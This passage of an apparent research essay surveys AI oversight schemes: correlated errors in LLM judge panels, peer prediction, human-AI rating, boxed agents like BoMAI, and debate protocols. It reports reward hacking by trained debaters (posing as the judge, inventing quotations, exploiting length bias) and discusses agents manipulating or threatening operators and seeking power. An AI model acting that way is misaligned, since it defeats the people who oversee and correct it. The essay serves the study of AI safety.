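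The effective number doesn't measure how accurate a majority will be. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, reports a panel of 21 judge configurations worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every one of its members. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, the majority of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent and the best single model 90.5. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority didn't always choose the right answer. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

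Choosing judges from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

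Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance, so the researchers used a measure that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and that judges favoured models similar to themselves. A large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

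The pattern is stronger in newer judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was right 93.3 per cent of the time, so combining them added little. The experiment does not identify the cause. If the answer key is wrong and all three judges are right, they appear to share an error, and such cases make up a larger share of the measured errors when judges make few mistakes of their own.

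Weaker models can add some independence. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The majority's accuracy rose from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent, still below the 93.3 per cent of the three judges alone. The researchers also compared majority voting with a 75 per cent threshold and two rules that discount judges who tend to fail together, and found that no rule was best everywhere. In one test, they reversed the answer key on pairs where judges swayed by the order of the responses had supported the less favoured one. The panel then looked more independent by the usual measure, but its majority became less reliable.

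We know less about human evaluators. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between four and six independent ones, about twice the figure for the models. But the answer key was the annotators' own majority opinion, so a mistake most of them made would have counted as the right answer. A vote also adds little when people all lack the same evidence, as Bowman and colleagues' hurried readers did.

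Letting evaluators talk to each other before voting may make the result worse. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), some groups of small language models confidently agreed on false claims after exchanging views. People may behave differently, but if they vote before they talk, an operator at least has a record of their separate opinions.

### Training against a panel

All these correlations come from answers that nobody had optimised against the panel. Studies from 2023 and 2024 had already found that training against several reward models reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate it, partly because the models share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains this mathematically. Disagreement between judges can reveal a mistake that only one of them makes, but not one that they all make.

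In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a small model on school mathematics problems, using the average score from four language models as its reward. Accuracy improved at first, then fell with further training while the average score kept rising. The panel gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but it did not prevent over-optimisation. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so this was a weaker test than one with four outside evaluators.

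### Disagreement as a warning

Even if a vote can't settle an answer, disagreement can show which answers need a closer look. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one language model answer a question, then scored the answer by how improbable its words were under a second model. The score is 2 if the second model gives every word a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every word one tenth. In one example, the first model confidently but wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and the second model assigns that date a low probability.

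On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the method gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one 73 per cent of the time. Using the first model's uncertainty about its own answers gave 59 per cent, and guessing would give 50. The method was less consistent on trivia questions, where the first model's uncertainty sometimes worked better. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters.

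A developer who can audit only one answer in ten could use such a score to choose which ones. But the score would never flag an error that both models share, so the developer should still pick some answers at random. The score would also make a poor reward, because an agent that lost reward for answers the second model rated unlikely would learn to repeat that model's errors.

### Peer prediction

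Evaluators may also vote carelessly if nobody can check them. Paying them to agree with the majority doesn't solve this, because they can all collect the full payment by accepting everything. Peer prediction is a family of methods for rewarding honest reports when nobody knows the right answer. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies it to language models. An expert sees one participant's report and tries to predict another participant's report. The first participant's score depends on how much their report improves the prediction.

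Suppose the expert gives a 40 per cent chance that a second reviewer will find an error in a proof. The first reviewer then points to a doubtful step, and the expert raises the estimate to 70 per cent. If the second reviewer finds an error, the first gets a good score. A reviewer who accepts every proof scores zero, because their verdicts give the expert no information.

The expert must be honest but can be much weaker than the participants, and the method reportedly resists deception by strong models. But it still rewards a report for its relation to other reports. If most participants hold the same false belief, a participant who states it helps the expert predict the others' reports. Peer prediction can therefore give evaluators a reason to read carefully, but it can't correct an error they all share.

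### Teams of people and AI raters

A person and an AI system may share fewer mistakes than two AI systems do. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI rater used web searches to judge each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was the most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that matched that verdict. The AI judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly. Paid online raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote.

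Although people did worse than the AI overall, they did better where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time and the human majority was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers chose the 62 per cent threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

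Accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent when people could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Part of this improvement may be due to practice, since the assisted ratings came from a later round. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdicts led people to follow it when it was wrong. By a still later round, the individual accuracy of unassisted raters had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent, and the AI's evidence no longer helped them. Seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate.

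This arrangement sends people only the verdicts the AI is unsure about, so its confident mistakes go unchecked. The published figures imply that the combined verdicts still contained roughly 205 mistakes, about 125 of them among the 1,638 sentences that people didn't judge. If those verdicts were rewards, an agent could earn full reward for any falsehood that the AI rater confidently judged true.

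Developers can't assemble a committee for every training episode. A commenter on a summary by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argued that a good enough AI could predict the committee's decision and use the prediction as feedback. Bridgers replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate. Even a perfect prediction would reproduce the committee's mistakes.

### Dividing an answer among specialists

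When an answer is too long for anyone to check in time, dividing it among several evaluators can be better than having them all vote on the whole. Five people with an hour each can closely check one chapter each of a five-chapter proof, whereas in a vote each would have an hour for the whole proof. Each part can also go to someone who knows the subject. Dividing the work makes more tasks convertible, provided that the whole answer is sound whenever all its parts are.

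In a well-organised proof, each lemma states what it assumes and establishes, so one more evaluator can check that the lemmas fit together without rereading their proofs. Most work isn't structured this way. Suppose an agent proposes a drug. A chemist confirms that the compound blocks its target at a certain concentration in the blood, a toxicologist confirms that the proposed dose is safe, and a statistician confirms that the trial is large enough to detect the predicted effect. All three are right, but the proposed dose produces only a hundredth of the concentration the drug needs. None of the specialists was responsible for comparing the dose with the required concentration, so the proposal earns full reward.

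Someone could be assigned to look for such gaps, but they would need to know enough about each subject to see which connections matter, and for the hardest proposals there may be no such person. Jain and colleagues' raters faced a milder version of this problem. They judged single sentences because the right verdict was easier to establish for a sentence than for a whole response. But a response about a medicine can mislead by leaving out a dangerous interaction, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

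When specialists divide the work, the developer also has to combine their verdicts. If ten specialists each accept sound work 95 per cent of the time, and all ten must approve a proposal, about 40 per cent of entirely sound proposals will fail. If the developer averages the verdicts instead, a proposal with one fatal flaw can score 0.9. Under either rule, a flaw reduces the agent's expected reward least in the section whose specialist is least likely to notice it, so training will favour flaws there.

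### An operator who watches the operator

In their 2019 discussion, Cohen suggested a different role for a second person. The room would have two halves, with one operator talking to BoMAI and another watching the first for signs of hypnosis. The second operator could only end the episode. They would also end it if the first operator tried to communicate with them, which would make it harder for the agent to influence the second operator through the first.

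Suppose honest work would earn 0.8 over the rest of the episode and manipulating the operator would earn 1. If the watcher catches a share d of manipulation attempts before they succeed, and an agent that is caught gets nothing, manipulation earns 1 − d on average. Honest work earns more once d exceeds 0.2. False alarms raise this threshold. If the watcher also stops one honest episode in ten, honest work earns 0.72 on average, and the watcher must catch more than 28 per cent of attempts. As with lie detectors, though, d should be the catch rate for the manipulation that is hardest to notice.

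Dai worried less about hypnosis than about persuasion, for instance through a series of answers that felt extremely insightful. An operator who has just understood something true may look as excited as one who has been persuaded of something false. The watcher would have to read the agent's arguments to tell the two apart, and those arguments could persuade the watcher too. A watcher is also little help against a short, plausible falsehood that the operator accepts calmly.

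Cohen thought people could adjust the arrangement and try again if it failed. Dai replied that blocking one form of manipulation after another would make people more likely to eventually reach a catastrophic one, such as a persuasive and harmful idea that the operator spread after leaving the room. Cohen wasn't convinced, because the agent would have no incentive to cause anything outside the room, and they left the question open.

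## Opposing AI agents that argue before a human judge

In his 2019 discussion with Dai, Cohen also suggested having the agent find faults in its own work. He would ask BoMAI in one episode how to build a safe AI without BoMAI's restrictions, and in the next why that proposal would fail. An operator who can't find the flaw in a design may still recognise it once BoMAI points it out.

Dai replied that the agent would choose its criticism to convince the operator, just as it had chosen its proposal. The operator would therefore need a third episode to ask what was wrong with the criticism, and a fourth to test that reply. Each time the operator established that an answer was bad, they would have to ask for another and test it the same way.

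The possible arguments form a tree, with the proposal at the root and each reply branching off the claim it answers. If every claim has five plausible replies and the argument runs six levels deep, the tree contains 5 + 5² + … + 5⁶ = 19,530 replies. At one episode a day, an operator would need more than 53 years to go through them. Dai pointed out that a scheme called debate was meant to have AI agents do this search. Two opposing agents each pick the reply that helps them most, so the operator reads only one path of six turns.

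### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game for two agents, usually called Alice and Bob:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each agent's reward is its chance of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

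The judge follows an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The verdict comes at the end of the exchange, so the reward still falls within the episode.

In the paper's example, someone asks where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate stops when one agent sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop as soon as the judge feels ready to decide, because the judge may have felt sure of Bali after Bob's first answer and equally sure of Alaska after Alice's objection.

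Neither agent lists every consideration about beaches, prices and weather. An agent also can't switch to a better answer partway through the debate. If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob suggested Bali, she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best choice, and Bob should have won.

A single path can be evidence about the whole tree because each agent had a reason to take the strongest branch available. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. A novice can't tell whether an opening move is good, but if two very strong players continue from it to the end, the novice can count the score. After training, the developer can ask for an answer without running a debate. A proxy reward can also replace the judge in most training debates.

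### From NP to PSPACE

A second agent helps the operator reward a correct claim that a satisfiability problem has no solution, which was hard to do with one agent. If Alice says there is no solution, Bob can win by producing values that work. Alice therefore has no reason to make that claim when she expects Bob to find such values, and the operator still only has to check a list of values.

More turns let the operator settle harder questions. Let H be a quick checking procedure. With one agent, the operator can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", which are the NP questions. With two agents, the operator can settle "is there an x such that, for every y, H accepts x and y together?" Alice chooses x, then Bob chooses y. The agent on the side of the truth can win, because if the answer is yes, Alice can choose an x that H accepts with any y, and if it is no, Bob can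 answer any x with a y that makes H reject the pair. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the questions the operator can settle.

If the number of turns can grow as fast as some fixed power of the question's length, the game covers PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible certificate in turn and reuse the same memory. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a quick judging procedure with which optimal play produces the right answer.

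One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. She must then state how many are in each half of the range, and her two figures must add up to 173. The true figures are 97 and 75, so at least one of hers is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice must split that half in the same way. After ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The same debate about all numbers of up to 100 digits takes about 330 splits, although no computer could test all those numbers one by one.

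The judge in this example does a little addition and one test. Bob has to do far more, because at every split he must know which count is wrong. The theorem assumes that both agents have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows a procedure that never errs. Irving and colleagues offer the theorem as an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

### Whether lies are harder to defend

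With a human judge, the scheme depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

Suppose the operator accepts true answers 90 per cent of the time and one well-argued falsehood every time. Bob then attacks whatever Alice says, which makes the operator drop the falsehood with probability e and drop a true answer they would have accepted with probability f. Alice's expected reward is 0.9(1 − f) for the truth and 1 − e for the falsehood. If e is 0.5 and f is 0.2, she gets 0.72 for the truth and 0.5 for the falsehood. But if e and f are equal and below 1, she still gets more for the falsehood. Debate helps only to the extent that Bob can talk the operator out of a falsehood more easily than out of a true answer.

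Cohen expected that an operator who moderated many such arguments would get noticeably better at dismissing bad reasoning than good reasoning, so sound reasoning would become the easiest way to seem convincing. Dai thought the operator might instead have many weak points, and that the debate would become a search for them. He didn't see how anyone could find out which was right without a superintelligent AI to test.

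Dai also described a move that an honest opponent might be unable to answer. Suppose Alice is about to lose. She tells the judge that Bob is manipulating them and will control them if they read another word from him. The judge can ask her to explain, but her explanation may be a manipulation too. The judge can't read Bob's reply without taking the risk she described.

Cohen proposed that when Alice accuses Bob of manipulation, the judge should stop reading Bob and give Alice a 25 per cent chance of winning. Dai objected that a real manipulator would then win 75 per cent of the time even when caught. Changing the percentage doesn't solve this. If an accuser wins with probability a, any agent whose chance of winning is below a can improve its odds by making a false accusation, and a manipulator who is caught still wins with probability 1 − a. If a were 0.9, agents would seldom gain from manipulation,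 but nearly every debate would end in an accusation.

Cohen's other answer was that the judge should keep reading and expect Alice to expose the manipulation by pointing out flaws in what Bob says. This assumes that exposing a manipulation is easier than carrying one out. Dai compared the cases where that assumption fails to a bug in network software that lets an attacker take over a computer by sending it a particular message. If people have any weakness like that, nothing Alice says will protect a judge who keeps reading Bob's arguments. Cohen had no further argument for the assumption.

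They agreed more easily about the danger outside the debate. Cohen said that without BoMAI's restrictions, either debater could gain by getting the operator to build another AI that would seize power and settle the debate in that debater's favour. They considered putting the debaters and the judge in a sealed room, where opening the door would end the episode.

### Obfuscated arguments

The prime-counting debate works because Bob can always find the false half. In 2020 the AI safety researchers Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when a debater can't. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so hard that the opponent can't find the flaw, even if both debaters know there is one. This had happened unplanned in Barnes's earlier experiments.

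For example, Alice might claim that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time on today's computers. Alice divides the possible divisors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows this, but finding the false claim amounts to factoring the number. If all the ranges look equally likely to him, he picks a true claim 999 times in 1,000 and loses. If he picks the false one, Alice splits that range and he has to guess again.

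The judge could also run the quick test here, but most debates have no such test. Bob may be confident that a drug will fail because he has learned about thousands of similar compounds, while Alice has a thousand-step argument that it will work, and neither of them can say which step is wrong. The judge can't simply reject every such argument, because a sound one would look the same.

### Writing out every step

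*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) avoids the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument. It starts from a fixed set of instructions that people would trust to settle the question if they had time to carry them out.

Suppose the question is whether most of 10,000 customer complaints concern safety. The instructions are to ask the operator about each complaint and keep a running total. Alice writes down all 10,000 answers and totals. Bob follows the same instructions and points to the first line he thinks is wrong. The operator then judges only that complaint or checks only that addition. Alice can't hide a false step among hard ones, because Bob can carry out every step himself.

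"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the agent with the correct answer can always expect the larger payoff, even if its computing time is limited to a set amount and its dishonest opponent has much more.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the debate uses probabilities. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes it as cross-examination. At each step, Alice states the probability of a particular result. For example, if the operator would call a complaint a safety matter seven times in ten, she should say 0.7. Bob can stop the debate at any probability he disputes, and the verifier then settles the dispute by consulting human judgement. The number of consultations grows more slowly than the length of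 the task.

Another measure of the operator's work is how much of the debate they must read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines the debate query complexity of a question as the smallest number of bits of the transcript that a verifier must inspect to decide it correctly. The paper concludes that even complex tasks may need very few human judgements. This measure doesn't include how difficult each judgement is.

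Writing everything out takes the agents a lot of work. An agent that submitted a large program would have to document how and why every part of it worked, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. The method also needs instructions that lead to the answer, and for many research questions nobody has any.

### Putting a probability on every step

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets the agents go back to examining only part of an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice must then choose a claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither agent can find a mistake in the probabilities, Bob wins.

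In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 0.999. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either. If she picks a range and says his figure is too low, she is right 999 times in 1,000, but each time he was off by only 0.001. The one time she is wrong, his figure was too high by 0.999, so on average she gains nothing. Bob's figures also imply that one of the 1,000 claims is false, which is what he would expect if the number isn't prime.

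The protocol has two guarantees. An honest Alice wins if she can break the question into claims that the agents can settle and if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the claims' probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computation than she does. The second guarantee doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument can make the operator miss a true answer but shouldn't make them accept a false one.

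The condition matters because small doubts can add up over a long chain of claims. If a conclusion needs k claims to be true and the probability of each falls by δ, the chance that all of them hold can fall by as much as kδ. With a δ of 0.001, that chance can fall from 1 to 0 for 1,000 claims, but only to 0.99 for ten. If the number were prime, Alice would lose with her 1,000 ranges even though every claim was true. She would need a shorter argument, such as one of the short certificates mathematicians have for showing that a number is prime. One stable argument is enough, but some true conclusions may not have one that the agents can find.

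The proof covers questions for which both a "yes" and a "no" have an argument that someone could check with the help of human judgement. The main theorem was wrong until recently because of how the first version defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

All this theory assumes that the protocol can consult human judgement and rely on it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for instance, represents human judgement as a function that returns 0 or 1 for every question. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), including Irving, who co-invented debate, doubt that this assumption fits research. They argue that when agents break a hard question of judgement into parts, experts will still disagree on some of them.

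The answers to the parts may also depend on one another. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that an AI system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own, and all ten assume the same theory of how such systems behave. A judge could assess each paper correctly and still be far too confident in the conclusion, because an error in the theory would undermine the evidence in all ten. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing protocol handles this satisfactorily.

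### Judges who can't see the evidence

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues unopposed for an answer. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human feedback. The results depend a good deal on why the judge needs help.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews early experiments in which judges answered questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) both found that judges did better with debate than with consultancy. The advantage shrank when judges could see the story, so some of it came from debaters finding the relevant passages. Consultancy may also have looked worse than it should, because these experiments often made the consultant defend an answer it would not have chosen.

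Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weak model judges the whole problem in subjects including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether rhetoric sways people who haven't read the story being debated. They showed each of 369 people one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to use a trick, such as padding, jargon, logical fallacies or putting too much weight on an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

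The other side's speeches stayed the same in every version, so no opponent answered the tricks. The result therefore measures people's susceptibility more than debate's ability to correct it. Exposing the tricks might have helped, since the 30 per cent of participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the rest. The researchers had also kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one language model.

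Participants were right 63 per cent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order. But the study used only four stories, each with a fixed order, so the difference may come from two of the stories being easier. Overall, participants' accuracy was close to chance. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time.

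### Judges who don't know the subject

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew, such as supersonic airliners. About half began with a false belief about the general subject. Participants chose between two claims, read an exchange, and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words.

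Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy. The percentages imply that 92 people read the debates, of whom 38 were right before and 53 after. This is a real improvement, but 53 out of 92 isn't clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

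Carro and colleagues pooled the verdicts of two groups who had read debates. Overall, 61 per cent of the verdicts were correct, but this rose to 74 per cent when readers rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could base rewards only on the confident verdicts, though training would then favour falsehoods that make people confident.

### Judges with less ability

Carro and colleagues got mixed results when language models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4 appeared to get worse, and a small Gemma model fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

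Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of variation. In their experiment, a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge saw the task, the solution and the arguments, and marked the solution right or wrong. The last column of the table gives the change in the judge's macro-F1 score compared with consultancy. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

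| Task | Debater (tasks solved alone) | Judge (tasks solved alone) | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

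Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two critic-judge pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without verifying it. A debater can therefore be much better than the judge at solving problems and still be no help as a critic. This pattern is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

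Where debate worked, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right ones as before, which is the more useful kind of improvement in a reward. Nearly all the benefit came from one good criticism, since further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

Elasky and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often weaker systems succeed in overseeing stronger ones in four games, one of which was debate. They expressed the gap in ability between the two systems in Elo points, a chess scale on which a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points in eleven games. For a given gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four games it succeeded less often as the stronger system improved.

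### Training on the judge's verdicts

Over-optimisation would appear when debaters are trained on the judge's verdicts, and nobody did that in these experiments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind did train debaters this way, using competition-style mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). One debater, Alice, wrote a solution, the other, Bob, criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25. One model learned both roles, while the judge stayed the same throughout.

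When Alice trained without an opponent, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or a critic. Three-tenths of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained such comments. When she trained against Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and her accuracy held near its peak. Her peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with Bob and 72.6 per cent without him, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers.

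The gain at the peak is small. Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy didn't collapse afterwards, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

Bob's reward depended only on Alice losing, and he didn't become an honest critic. Early in training he often admitted that a solution was correct, but later he rarely did, even when his instructions told him to confirm correct work. In trial runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. The researchers had to restrict him to 50 to 150 words, but this limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They expect that agents trained by debate will exploit the judge unless developers take measures like this.

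They also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob then often invented quotations from Alice's solution, and the judge easily believed him. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable again and restored her accuracy almost to its level with the stronger judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

Another experiment nearly tests the assumption about lies. The researchers first rewarded Bob for classifying fixed solutions correctly, and he learned to do it well. They then rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, but he had great difficulty doing this and improved slowly.

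Nobody has published a comparable training run with human judges. Mathematics problems also contain everything needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues note that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody reveals the coin. In the earlier drug proposal, an opposing agent could have pointed out the mismatch between dose and concentration that the specialists missed. But if nobody has tried the drug in patients, neither agent can show the result, so the judge can only reward the better-argued prediction.

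## Testing answers outside the episode and improving the evaluator

Someone could try the drug to find out whether it works. In his 2019 discussion with Dai, Cohen suggested using such tests to improve the operator. He would send an eminent cancer researcher into the room to ask BoMAI for a research proposal. The researcher would reward BoMAI for how promising the proposal looked, then leave and test it. If the proposal turned out to be worthless, the researcher could go back in knowing one path that fails. Cohen thought a correct idea would probably appear after enough repetitions, since each new proposal would have to seem plausible to a better-trained evaluator.

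The test result never becomes a reward. Suppose the researcher gives the first proposal 0.95 and finds three months later that it doesn't work. The 0.95 stands, because if the reward depended on the outcome, the agent would have a reason to influence the outside world. The result changes only how the researcher judges later proposals. If they would now give a similar proposal only 0.2, the agent can earn more by proposing something else. It still gains nothing when a drug works, so it will propose a working drug only when that is the most convincing proposal it has left.

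The agent also has to learn that the researcher's judgement has changed. A language model would learn this from further training on the researcher's new scores. BoMAI could in principle work it out before receiving any new scores. Cohen and colleagues penalise world-models for the memory they use during an episode but not between episodes, so an accurate world-model can include the researcher's visit to the laboratory. BoMAI might then predict which proposals the visit had discredited.

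Cohen and colleagues describe a version with a team. After people discover that a convincing solution was faulty, several of them use what they learned to judge its replacement together. They then use another episode to have BoMAI make the strongest case against the replacement. If that case convinces them, Cohen and colleagues expect the team to be even better at judging later proposals.

An extra episode might take a day and a laboratory test several months, so the team could save a lot of time. But the criticism can also mislead them. If they reject a sound proposal because of a false argument, they become worse at judging than before, and only a test outside the episode would show them their mistake.

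### How many tests the loop needs

Suppose convincing errors come in families, and the false proposals in each family fail for the same reason. One family might propose drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish but never reach the tumour in a patient. The researcher accepts true proposals 90 per cent of the time, and always accepts a proposal from a family they haven't learned to recognise. Each test takes three months and teaches them to reject one family.

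The agent offers whatever earns the most reward, so it offers false proposals as long as any family of them remains. With k families, the researcher has to run k failed tests before the agent offers a true proposal. Testing ten families would take two and a half years, and testing a hundred would take 25 years.

The researcher does much better if they can generalise from each failure. If every test lets them recognise a tenth of the remaining families, k × 0.9ⁿ are left after n tests. The table shows how many tests it takes before fewer than one is left.

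| Families of convincing errors | Each test removes one family | Each test removes a tenth of those left |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 tests (25 years) | 44 tests (11 years) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 tests (250 years) | 66 tests (16.5 years) |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 tests (250,000 years) | 132 tests (33 years) |

In the middle column, the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of families. In the last column, it grows with the logarithm of the number of families, so squaring that number from a thousand to a million only doubles the tests. Cohen's proposal is practical for hard problems only if people learn roughly as the last column assumes, or if there are few convincing errors to begin with. The loop also has to take fewer tests than ordinary research. If one in fifty of the researcher's own ideas works, finding one without any AI takes 50 tests on average.

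The loop is most useful for tests that are too slow to run within an episode but quick enough to repeat many times. If a test takes a second, testing a thousand families is practical, but the operator could instead run the test before the episode ends and use the result as the reward.

Now suppose the tests can't reveal one of the families, such as drugs that shrink tumours during the trial but cause heart disease twenty years later. The researcher never learns to reject these drugs, and the agent offers a true proposal only after every family has been eliminated, so the loop must end with one of them. If a thousand families appear in random order, this one will turn up after about 500 failed tests on average. The researcher would then see a drug pass its trial and conclude that the method had worked.

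The loop also works only if people can undo the harm a bad proposal causes. A failed experiment on cells wastes some time and money, but a failed trial can kill patients. Cohen and colleagues recommend tinkering only as a response to deception inside the box, not to failures that threaten human existence. Tinkering also doesn't suit tasks that people must get right the first time.

They take more seriously the danger that BoMAI might demand high rewards by threatening to cause damage outside. They still aren't very worried, partly because BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. But an operator who follows Cohen's loop has to act on what BoMAI proposes. The operator can refuse to test a proposal that comes with an open threat, but doing nothing no longer protects them from a proposal whose dangers they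 haven't noticed.

### What repeated patching leaves behind

Cohen wanted to use trial and error against manipulation too, for instance by adding the second operator who watches the first. Dai thought it was riskier to block each method of manipulation and rerun the agent than to switch to an entirely different design after the first failure.

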